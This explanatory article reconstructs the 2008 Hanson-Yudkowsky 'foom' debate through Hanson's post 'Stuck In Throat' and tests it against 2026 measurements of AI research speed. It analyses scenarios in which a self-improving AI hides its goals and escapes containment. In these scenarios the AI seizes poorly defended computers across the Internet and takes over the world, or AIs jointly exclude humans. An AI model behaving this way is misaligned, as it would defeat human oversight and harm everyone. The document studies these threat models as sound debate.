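# Robin Hanson's "Stuck In Throat": his objections to Eliezer Yudkowsky's hard-takeoff scenario

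## What did Hanson say he could not accept, and in what debate?

*Stuck In Throat* is a blog post of about 500 words that the economist Robin Hanson published on 30 November 2008. It restates Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of how artificial intelligence would arrive, as Hanson understood it, and identifies the parts Hanson found hard to accept. In that account, a single AI improves itself from far below human ability to far above it within days, and can then take over the world. Such a jump is generally called a hard takeoff, though the two men mostly called it "foom". It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites the methods by which it thinks, so that each gain helps to produce the next.

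Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but on this subject he relied most on economists' findings about growth. Yudkowsky, who had no doctorate, was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worked on what he called friendly AI, meaning an AI whose makers know its goals and have chosen them well. The two shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and argued there in about fifty posts between 12 November and 15 December 2008. Guests Carl Shulman and James Miller added a few more.

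Most people now read the exchange in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book that Yudkowsky's institute published. It includes the debaters' own comments under each post but leaves out nearly everyone else's. The two men debated again in person in June 2011, and the LessWrong Wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists further posts from 2014 and 2017.

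### The argument up to 30 November

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He compared it to the nearest real case he knew, that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this for years. The team displaced nobody and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asked why anyone should find a self-improving AI more plausible than UberTool.

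On 18 November, in *Setting the Stage*, Hanson quantified his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that somebody should be working on friendly machines. They disagreed about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. The second figure is only Hanson's guess at a lower bound, so it is weak evidence of how sure Yudkowsky was.

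Hanson also complained that he had not yet seen the analysis behind the higher number. When none came, he wrote his own version of Yudkowsky's argument in *AI Go Foom*. (The book dates this post 10 November, which cannot be right, since the post quotes the one of 18 November.) In Hanson's version, a machine can rewrite all of its own code, which a human brain in practice cannot, so its intelligence must grow at a faster rate and eventually overcome any head start. If the difference in rates is big enough, one computer could go from below human intelligence to ruling the world in a few days. Hanson asked whether this was close enough to deserve an answer. Yudkowsky replied with a rather different outline, apologised twice for having written it in a rush, and added that Hanson seemed to expect to know what he would say next and was wrong about it. The opening words of *Stuck In Throat*, "Let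 me try again", refer to this failed attempt.

By the end of the month the argument had also become heated. Yudkowsky had imagined a state with a one-day lead in running human researchers as software, which might use that day to speed them up to a million times human pace. Shulman had added that no American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a project in private hands. Hanson answered on 29 November with *Total Tech Wars*. He argued that every new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe any technology as a war. He considered this description dangerous because it is self-fulfilling, since a total war exists exactly when a large enough group believes that it does. Anyone who thinks that AI in particular must end with one winner therefore needs to explain how AI differs from other large inventions.

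Yudkowsky disliked the phrase, which he thought inflammatory, but he did sketch such an account in the comments. If progress is smooth, nobody gets far ahead, even if nobody shares. If it is somewhat steep, a participant who hoards discoveries can pull ahead by compound interest, and sharing prevents this. If it has upward cliffs, one participant can make a discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world, even if everybody shared everything until the day before. Hanson's self-fulfilling fears could matter only in the somewhat steep case, and Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in the case with cliffs. Hanson said he was still waiting for an argument that it did.

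The next day, in *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky tried to separate the technical claim from its frightening associations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Yudkowsky argued that a technology might give a person or machine a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else, and that the person or machine might still choose not to kill, starve or command anybody. He asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", meaning what Hanson would do if the scenario turned out to be true, whatever odds he gave it. *Stuck In Throat* has the same date and comes directly after this post in the sequence.

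### The scenario and the concession

Hanson describes the scenario in four paragraphs. In the first, a stupid AI makes itself smarter sometime in the next few decades. Its progress is slow and quiet for a long time, then so fast that it goes from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week. The world hardly notices the AI while it is stupid, and once it is smart it can take over without warning.

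The second paragraph gives the reason. Unlike humans, an AI can change its architecture, the basic design of its mind. How long an AI needs depends on the architecture it starts with, and the existing ones are so bad that an AI built on them would take an eternity. Success will come from hard, mathematical thinking of the kind that produced Bayes nets, which are diagrams that link causes and effects by probabilities. Such thinking yields deep insights that lead to far better architectures.

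According to the third paragraph, nobody can contain an AI that is much smarter than humans, and it will achieve whatever ends it has. How it behaved while still below human level is poor evidence of what those ends are. Its makers have no idea what it wants unless they have carefully proved that it wants what they think it wants. According to the fourth paragraph, anyone who cannot prevent every other attempt to build such an AI should therefore try to be first, with a friendly one.

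Hanson wrote that he did not disagree with the last paragraph. Because it begins "In such a situation", he was accepting its inference but not its premises. He agreed that racing to build a friendly AI would be reasonable if an AI could overtake everyone within a week and nobody could contain it, read its goals beforehand or stop all the other projects.

In the thread under *Singletons Rule OK*, Hanson first answered the request for a line of retreat by saying that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight so that he or those who most shared his values would win. Yudkowsky objected that this was not a retreat, and said he would have settled for a single line about regulations to slow AI down. Hanson then said that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition, given these assumptions, and that he had tried to make this clear in *Stuck In Throat*. But he still maintained that telling the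 world you are building an AI that will take it over sounds to the world like a declaration of war. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket, and that his project had not yet stabbed anyone in the throat.

Hanson's closing remark in that thread connects the dispute over wording to the factual one. For Hanson, whether Yudkowsky's plan was prudent or reckless depended on whether the scenario was true. A person who steps on an ant may hardly be trying, though the ant may see a total war. But a person who announces the intention and has badly underestimated the ant is in for trouble. Similarly, if new AIs cannot easily take over the world, projects that say they plan to do so may provoke serious conflict for nothing.

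Hanson did not later withdraw the concession. On 7 December he wrote that Yudkowsky should push ahead anyway if he was sure. In the comments on *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky's post of 15 December, Hanson imagined a dozen people around a pedestal holding a ring of unlimited power. If they could not make a deal and someone was about to take the ring, he said he would take it himself, provided he expected to use it better than that person would. He also approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans even at small odds, but worried that people who overrated those odds would neglect other futures that deserved attention.

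### What stuck

Hanson wrote that the hardest thing to believe was that the AI would get smart so very rapidly. He measured the speed by doubling time and gave an hour as his example. He said such growth was far out of proportion to past growth rates, to what past trends would suggest, and to what most of the AI researchers he had talked to expected. He thought the next great economic transition might bring a world economy that doubled every week to month, but he was troubled by a timescale so much shorter than "team lead times and reaction times". He asked Yudkowsky for more detailed arguments on this point above all.

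A lead time is how far one project is ahead of its nearest rival, measured in time. How much a lead matters depends on how it compares with the doubling time. Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve and one is six months behind. The leader's advantage is then a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lead time divided by the doubling time. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, and the rival can still compete. If it doubles every month, the factor is 64, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million. If it doubles every hour, a lead of a single day is worth a factor of nearly 17 million. Fast growth alone therefore turns an ordinary lead, of the kind companies and laboratories routinely hold over one another, into a decisive advantage.

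Anyone who might want to interfere needs time to react. Rivals have to notice a breakthrough and copy it, and governments have to agree on what to do. In his post of 7 December, Hanson described the takeoff that Yudkowsky feared as one in which the AI is never both visible and weak enough for others to destroy. If the AI grew more slowly, there would be a period when it was both.

He accepted that architecture can affect how fast an AI grows, so a good enough architecture might produce the growth he found incredible. His second objection was therefore that he "must also have trouble believing" that humans would soon discover new architectures that made so much difference. He did not claim that no such architecture exists.

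Three shorter doubts close the post, each in the form of a question.

- Does a single "smarts" parameter really capture most of what diverse AIs can do? The scenario moves an AI along one line, from stupider than humans to smarter. If ability has many dimensions, an AI might be above humans on some and below them on others, and even the arithmetic above, which treats ability as one number, would need more care.
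- Could the makers see what an AI wants by slowing its growth as it approaches human level? The third paragraph of the scenario assumes that early behaviour reveals little, and Hanson was asking about behaviour at a later and more telling stage.
- Might faster brain emulations find it easier to track and manage a foom? A brain emulation, or "em", is a human brain copied into software and run on a computer. Hanson expected ems to arrive before hand-coded AI, and an em on fast hardware would not be limited to human reaction times.

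Hanson barely disputed the claim that nobody can contain a much smarter AI. In the second and third questions, he suggests ways to act before an AI is much smarter, or to have faster minds keep watch, but he doesn't claim that people could control one afterwards.

### Fast, or local?

A day later Yudkowsky described the disagreement differently. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first of three daily posts setting out his case at length, he said that most critics object to the "fast" part of the scenario, whereas Hanson had objected to the "local" part. A local takeoff stays inside a single AI or project and leaves the rest of the world behind. In *Stuck In Throat*, however, Hanson found speed the hardest thing to believe and did not use the word "local".

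Yudkowsky still had grounds for the label. In mid-November Hanson had listed about fifteen factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky replied that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title for the list. On 7 December, in *Wrapping Up*, Hanson came to describe the disagreement the same way, writing that "the real sticking point seems to be locality."

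The change of emphasis is smaller than it looks, because a short doubling time turns a modest lead into an overwhelming one. But this assumes that each project keeps its gains to itself. If projects buy or copy one another's improvements, or if those improvements leak, all of them can advance very quickly and stay close together. Hanson described such a world on 7 December, where AIs get better mostly by accumulating content, the many small, separable pieces of knowledge and skill that a system holds within its architecture. He thought the whole AI sector might grow very fast in that world, but he still found it hard to imagine one project zooming far ahead. His considered position thus allowed for rapid growth across the world as a whole, but not in a single machine in a basement.

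The book has no comment by either author under *Stuck In Throat*, so Yudkowsky's answers have to come from his later posts. In two of them he complained that Hanson had misdescribed him. At the end of *Hard Takeoff*, on 2 December, Yudkowsky wrote that the summary in which a primitive AI fooms into a sophisticated one did not fully represent his views, and was "just one entry in the bestiary, albeit a major one". He did not name the post he had in mind, but the description fits the first paragraph of *Stuck In Throat*. On 3 December, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he tried to summarise Hanson's view, which he described as a belief in many specialised AIs that trade skills and take off together. He warned that he might be attacking a straw man, and said that Hanson had done the same to him.

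That post also shows what Hanson got wrong. Yudkowsky thought several paths were possible. In one, which was his nightmare, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that is dumber than they are but much faster, and it improves itself all the way to superintelligence. In another, the only way he saw to a friendly AI, programmers with strong insight deliberately build a mind that can modify itself with provable precision. He also allowed, as less likely, that programmers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability without the AI contributing much to its own improvement. Hanson's summary mixes up the first two paths by having the stupid AI of the nightmare improve itself thanks to the deep mathematical insight that Yudkowsky reserved for the careful project. This weakens Hanson's second objection somewhat, because doubts about how soon anyone will have deep insights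 matter less if shallow ones are enough.

The correction does not affect Hanson's main objection. Yudkowsky himself had written on 1 December that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and that the result would be far smarter than anything else around.

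## Could an AI go from far below human ability to far above it within a week?

An AI that doubled its ability every hour, a rate Hanson offered only as an example, would be about 4 × 10⁵⁰ times as capable after a week (168 doublings). Ten days later, in *What Core Argument?*, he guessed that the scenario needs "over twenty orders of magnitude" of growth, "or sixty doublings" (more precisely, about 66). By ability he meant something like economic output. The world has about 10¹⁰ people, so a machine that can overpower it must be roughly that many times as capable as one person, and presumably it starts far below human ability. To fit 66 doublings into a week, it would have to double about every two and a half hours.

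Yudkowsky thought that twenty orders of magnitude in a week was too many. He expected people to need some years to push an AI up to a critical point. He estimated two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, and some more after that. Two to six orders is 7 to 20 doublings, which in a week would mean one every 8 to 25 hours, still far faster than any in the economic record.

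Hanson also expected sudden acceleration. He forecast a world economy that doubles every week to month, based on a long record of earlier accelerations. In a 1998 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted world output with successive eras of hunting, farming and industry. Output grew exponentially within each era, and each era grew very roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. An economy that now takes about fifteen years to double would take a few weeks after another jump of a few hundredfold. Cutting the doubling time from fifteen years to one hour would take a jump of about 130,000-fold. The record contains too few jumps to support any forecast strongly, but the scenario lies far beyond its precedents.

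Hanson also cited what most AI researchers told him, but that support has weakened. The blogger Noah Smith, introducing Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), wrote that AI researchers and entrepreneurs widely believed self-improving AI would lead to a fast takeoff.

### A feedback loop that the past lacked

Yudkowsky replied that the growth record comes from a different process. Natural selection shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, and then brains that hardly changed produced science and technology. Scientists did not use their discoveries to redesign the brain. But an AI asked for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories could replace its own algorithm with the solution, and then work on the next problem with an improved mind.

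In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky used bonds to illustrate the effect of a feedback loop. An investor who spends the interest accumulates money along a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest instead, earnings are proportional to what has already accumulated. The equation becomes dy/dt = my, and its solution, y = eᵐᵗ, is compound interest. More generally, Yudkowsky replaced the curve that describes progress without the loop, y = F(t), with dy/dt = F(y). He used these equations to explain why he did not expect the future to continue past trends, but he did not think anyone could forecast a real AI by solving them.

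In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he applied the recipe to Moore's Law, by which computer chips double in speed about every eighteen months. He imagined that the engineers who design the chips also run on them as software. After eighteen months the engineers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and the whole endless series adds up to 36 months. In continuous form, with y as the research time the engineers have experienced, dy/dt = eʸ. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at a finite time C. (If speed rises continuously and not in steps, the same starting rate gives about 26 months.)

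This curve has the same shape as the scenario in *Stuck In Throat*. The first seven doublings take almost three years and make the engineers 128 times faster. All the rest happen in the last nine days. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, and Yudkowsky called the set-up wholly unrealistic because it makes minds faster but not better. He wanted a clear contrast between a strong feedback loop and a weak one. He guessed that Intel's human engineers, given chips from ten years ahead, would double chip speeds every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, whereas chips six doublings ahead would make the entire civilisation of engineers who are themselves software run 64 times faster.

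Hanson noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree that chip designers depend little on their computers. If Harris was right, the example favours Hanson, because a fairly strong feedback loop had by then been running in the chip industry for decades and had produced only ordinary exponential growth.

Yudkowsky also recognised that recursive self-improvement can stall. A compiler, a program that translates code into a faster form, can optimise itself once, gain perhaps 50 percent in speed, and never improve again. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared such systems to a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one more neutron on average, but grows explosively if it releases slightly more than one. He therefore expected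 an AI either to "flatline" or to "foom". He thought steady progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

### Other sources of a jump

In *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky added causes that do not depend on recursion alone, the simplest being more hardware. An AI on a thousand processors might be improving so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It could then seize poorly defended computers across the Internet, or rent more. He allowed that ten thousand times the hardware might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, which would cut fifty years to five, still far longer than a week. But every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware, and he thought this could carry the process past the threshold of a chain reaction. He also argued that a program that made good use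 of the hardware could think much faster than people, because a processor of the time took two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second.

Yudkowsky expected insight to produce a further jump once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. An AI that can edit its own code but cannot rewrite the field's standard textbook still depends on its programmers for ideas. Once it can do both, it can develop the theory behind its own design as well as write the code.

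Yudkowsky's third piece of evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex six times, yet humans built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees did not. Evolution also did not slow down as it approached human intelligence, since each step in the human line did not take ten times as long as the last. Yudkowsky inferred that better brain designs had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. He called the case for a sudden threshold only a "light suggestion", because the two lines separated long enough ago for many complex changes to build up. The comparison is also evidence about blind evolution below the human level, while the hard-takeoff scenario depends on a claim about deliberate design above it.

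When Hanson pressed him on this, Yudkowsky answered that the human mind has many visible flaws. He thought scientists spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas that correcting this alone would speed up the thinking part of science a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Seeing a flaw shows that something better is possible, but not how long the repair would take, which is what they disagreed about.

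### Is a week a special length of time?

Yudkowsky's most unusual argument, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, was that a takeoff within a week sounds extreme only to humans. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and needs more than a century to take 10¹⁹. Yudkowsky considered this range of four orders of magnitude narrow, so he concluded that an AI that takes off at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century, and that in the slow case a faster AI will overtake it.

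Yudkowsky compared this to telling someone who buys a lottery ticket that the ticket will lose. Only one combination among millions wins, but the buyer may think the odds are fifty-fifty because "win" and "lose" sound like two equal possibilities. He thought people likewise give too much weight to the few timescales familiar to them.

The odds in the lottery comparison can be calculated because the machine treats every combination alike and the number of combinations is known. Nothing comparable makes each order of magnitude equally likely for the length of an AI takeoff, or fixes where the range ends. If the range runs from the Planck time, a tiny unit used in physics, to the age of the universe, it covers about 61 orders of magnitude, and the four between a week and a century get less than 7 percent of the probability. But if someone expects a takeoff to last between eight minutes and 1,600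 years, the range covers only eight orders, and the same four get half the probability. There is also reason to expect human timescales, since people design the early systems, build the factories and run the experiments. Hanson replied with a joke about a Monty Python character who is so awed by the size of the universe that she gives up her liver.

Yudkowsky called this "a pretty naive version" of the argument, and two days later he stopped insisting on a one-week timescale. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he wrote that a two-year foom would still be enough for his argument. Two years is about 10¹⁷ steps, which is in the middle of the range he had just described as too narrow to hit.

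The concession changes the dispute considerably, because even Hanson's 66 doublings, spread over two years, would take eleven days each, which is within the range he forecast for the world economy. Hanson could no longer object that such growth was unheard of, only that a single project would not be alone in growing that fast. He answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but had happened before.

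### Why Hanson expected no explosion

Hanson agreed that feedback can speed up growth, but he denied that this was new. Larger populations contain more people to invent things. Cheaper transport widens markets, wider markets allow more specialised industries, and some of those industries improve transport. Dozens of factors change together, linked by several such loops, yet overall growth has usually been exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He thought Yudkowsky had picked out two quantities that speed each other up and left everything that slows them down out of his equations. Yudkowsky replied that none of these loops creates a product that redesigns the mind at the start of the chain.

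Hanson's *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* criticizes "flatline or foom" through an imaginary business plan. Nearly all of the many demand models the founders examine fall into two classes: a slow one, in which they lose a million dollars, and a fast one, in which they make billions. The venture therefore looks like a good investment even if the fast class has only a 0.1 percent chance. The flaw is that very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however many of the models allow it. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law prevents such growth. Hanson replied that he had never claimed nothing grows explosively, only that finding a model that does is weak evidence that the real thing will.

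Hanson also argued that growth tends to slow because people take the easy gains first. Yudkowsky replied that human organisations have handicaps, such as poor incentives and interfering regulators, that a single mind would not share. That may be true, but it does not answer Hanson's argument, because a single mind would also make its easiest improvements first.

A disagreement about method underlay these exchanges. Hanson argued in *Test Near, Apply Far* that people should test new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. Economists had tested their growth models for decades, while Yudkowsky had devised his idea of recursion for an event nobody had observed. Yudkowsky asked which tested concepts could have predicted human intelligence before it appeared, and Hanson conceded that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence. The example shows that well-tested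 ideas can miss a sharp break in history, but it doesn't help in choosing among untested ones.

### The exponent that decides it

A simple equation captures most of this dispute. Suppose an AI's ability, y, improves at the rate dy/dt = yᵖ. The exponent p is higher the more extra research a more capable AI gets done, and lower the harder each next improvement is to find. Each doubling of ability then takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before. The last column of the table below assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

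| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings before ability doubles every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 percent longer | never |
| 1 | the same | never |
| 1.1 | 7 percent shorter | about 131 |
| 1.5 | 29 percent shorter | about 26 |
| 2 | half | about 13 |

When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, the doubling time keeps getting longer, and above 1, growth reaches infinity in finite time. Yudkowsky's keyhole is therefore p = 1 in theory, but in practice it includes values close to 1, because real growth covers a limited range and the curves separate slowly. At 0.9 or 1.1, a thousandfold gain in ability changes the doubling time only by a factor of two, so people watching would see something close to steady exponential growth.

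An exponent slightly above 1 is not enough for the scenario either. With p at 1.1, an AI needs about 131 doublings to go from doubling every year to doubling every hour, but Hanson's whole scenario has only about 66. A takeoff within a week requires an exponent well above 1 over much of the range, or a large boost from another source, such as a sudden gain in hardware.

### The pace of progress by late 2026

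If AI greatly speeds up its own development, each doubling of its ability should come sooner than the last. The longest relevant series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model completes it half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at 196.5 days over the whole series and 130.8 days since 2023. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months (about 110 days).

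The estimates use different tasks and overlapping periods, so we can't tell from them how much the doubling time has shrunk. But the latest figure seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain.

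Faster progress in AI is not enough to show that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear speed-up in several measures around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People introduced that method, so a speed-up from it resembles one of Hanson's occasional jumps more than recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI also warned that the speed-up may not extend beyond fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

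The most direct evidence of a loop comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at the AI developer Anthropic. They concluded that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks faster than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at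 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

A single doubling of the pace also doesn't determine p. A company that gets one lasting boost from its AI tools has, in Yudkowsky's terms, bought one bond. Sustained recursion would produce further speed-ups at shorter and shorter intervals, and Anthropic's data cover too short a time to show whether that is happening.

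All of this is far slower than the scenario, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is about 2,600 times longer than an hour. At that pace a week adds less than 5 percent, and 66 doublings take twenty years. It's also slower than Hanson's own forecast of a doubling every week to month, though his forecast is for economic output and the 3.6 months is for task length. The two-year version is harder to dismiss. Growing by two to six orders of magnitude in two years requires a doubling every 37 to 110 days, and the current trend in task length matches the slow end of that range.

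But today's pace comes from people and AI working together, and Yudkowsky's prediction concerned what happens once the AI no longer needs the people. He wrote that until an AI could make substantial improvements to itself, its programmers would have to improve it without any benefit from recursion. The finding at Anthropic is modest evidence against that claim, since the benefit seems to have begun while people still direct the work.

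People direct the research partly because models remain weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Work that only people can do limits the overall speed of research. If people do a fifth of the research at their usual pace, the whole cannot go more than five times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. That limit disappears once people's share falls to zero, and measurements made before then cannot show how fast research would go afterwards.

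METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If ten years of progress at the current rate took three months, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about every three days. That is faster than Hanson expected the world economy to grow, but more than sixty times slower than doubling every hour.

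## Could a new design put one AI project far ahead of all the others?

Even if AI as a whole grew very fast, one project could overpower the rest only if it had something its rivals lacked and could not quickly get. In the scenario Hanson summarised, this was a new architecture. His second objection was that people would not soon find one so powerful. He gave this objection only one sentence in *Stuck In Throat*, but a week later, in *Wrapping Up*, he suspected that the whole disagreement came down to how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people can find new insights into it.

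Yudkowsky answered on 11 December that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and architecture is mostly about deep insights. He thought a mind's power came much more from being able to learn many things than from already knowing them. Hanson emphasized content, which for him included both facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and anything within an architecture that helps a mind direct its attention well, such as a baby's inborn expectations about which patterns to look for.

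### Why Hanson bet on content

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool keeps its improvements to itself, and he thought the history of Engelbart's team showed why that rarely works. Effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software.

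Yudkowsky explained the failure differently, in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. Engelbart's tools left the hard part of the work, the thinking, to the user. Suppose he expected cutting and pasting to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2 percent. And if a team makes only 1 percent of the advances it uses, a 50 percent boost to its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape both limits by doing the thinking itself and taking over more and more of the work that outsiders had done. That is a demanding condition, since a project has to take over most of the research and production it depends on before it can pull far ahead of the world.

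On 1 December Hanson defended Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team wrote common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, the self-revising program, and concluded that it stalled because it had too little knowledge. His team meant to give Cyc enough knowledge to start asking questions, reading and learning for itself. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's life. Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it.

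Yudkowsky called nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with random symbols to see what the program could still do. In his view, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would turn out to contain no knowledge of the real world. Hanson objected that the same substitution would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. That is a fair objection to the test, but it doesn't show that Cyc's knowledge was real. By 2011 Hanson himself had written that Cyc still did not learn fast, and that Lenat might have gathered too little content or the wrong kind.

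In his case against architecture, Hanson also imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and gives it just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he thought "nowhere near enough". By his own standard, the AI would need about 66 such insights. But a million is already the top of the range that Yudkowsky thought an AI had to cover between its critical point and nanotechnology, so the calculation does little to settle how many insights are enough. Hanson made a stronger objection when he asked where a dense series of them would come from, since in his reading of AI research he had found mostly new arrangements of a few old ideas.

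Hanson also looked at who had gained from earlier jumps in growth. Early humans displaced their nearest rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking land and half by neighbours copying them and intermarrying. Industry gave its pioneers an advantage, but it did not let a city such as Edinburgh take over the world. He thought the gains had spread more widely each time, mainly because information leaked more easily. In 2013 he called such comparisons a "useful, if weak" starting point, which seems right because the trend has only three data points.

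### Can AIs trade what they have learned?

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that content would not spread easily between AIs. Even two AIs with identical code would each form their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, and whatever they then built on those concepts would effectively be in different languages. Sharing would be much harder between AIs with different architectures. Programmers in 2008 could buy example data for a new AI, but not the knowledge another AI had already extracted from that data. They found it easier to let each program learn from scratch, and cheaper computing would make that easier still.

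Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to improvements in code. He argued that an AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI that runs on different code. A few general algorithms might be worth trading, but an AI that could understand and install them could already do AI theory, and he expected a takeoff to have begun by then. Each AI's gains would therefore mostly help that AI improve further.

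This led him to sort possible futures into those his analysis allowed and those it did not.

| Course of events | Yudkowsky's view in December 2008 |
|---|---|
| Programmers with partial insight build a crude, fast mind that improves itself to superintelligence | Possible, and his nightmare |
| Programmers push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, with little self-improvement | Possible but less likely, and partly "a hit against me" |
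| Programmers with strong insight build a mind that modifies itself with provable precision | Possible, and the only route he saw to friendly AI |
| A crude self-improving AI climbs to the level of a very smart human, then stops | Ruled out |
| Programmers push an AI past human level, and it goes on improving smoothly without understanding its own workings | Ruled out |
| Many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and take off together with the whole economy | Ruled out |

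The last row is Yudkowsky's reading of Hanson's forecast. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that young technologies normally have a wide variety of designs, as when inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Then people learn what works, popular designs gain from their scale, and competitors settle into small variations on a standard. He expected AI developers with real customers to settle on standards too, and to beat loners who started from scratch. He also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

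### What if the AIs advance together?

Yudkowsky's strongest reply applies even if no single AI wins. If AIs share their improvements and advance together, people still cannot install those improvements, because the brain is tangled and undocumented and did not evolve to be upgraded. In such an economy, he wrote, humans would be like a country in which no one can invest.

Yudkowsky pointed out that comparative advantage, economists' usual reason for saying that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade, fails when training, supervising and checking a worker costs more than the work is worth. An AI that thinks far faster than people would not spend what feels to it like a year explaining an idea to a human, only to get a slow and probably wrong answer. Under *Wrapping Up*, he called this the weak point of Hanson's position. He said it is much easier to argue that no AI outruns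 the other AIs than that AIs as a group don't outrun us. If the AIs placed no value on people, they would all gain by excluding people from the system.

Hanson answered that AIs would rely on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, so they would not want to threaten those institutions. He thought it would be hard to exterminate humans while preserving them. He also asked why AIs should be wholly selfish just because nobody had explicitly designed them to be friendly. Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He thought an AI could monitor all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code, so AIs could agree to cut humans out without much fear of being betrayed by one another.

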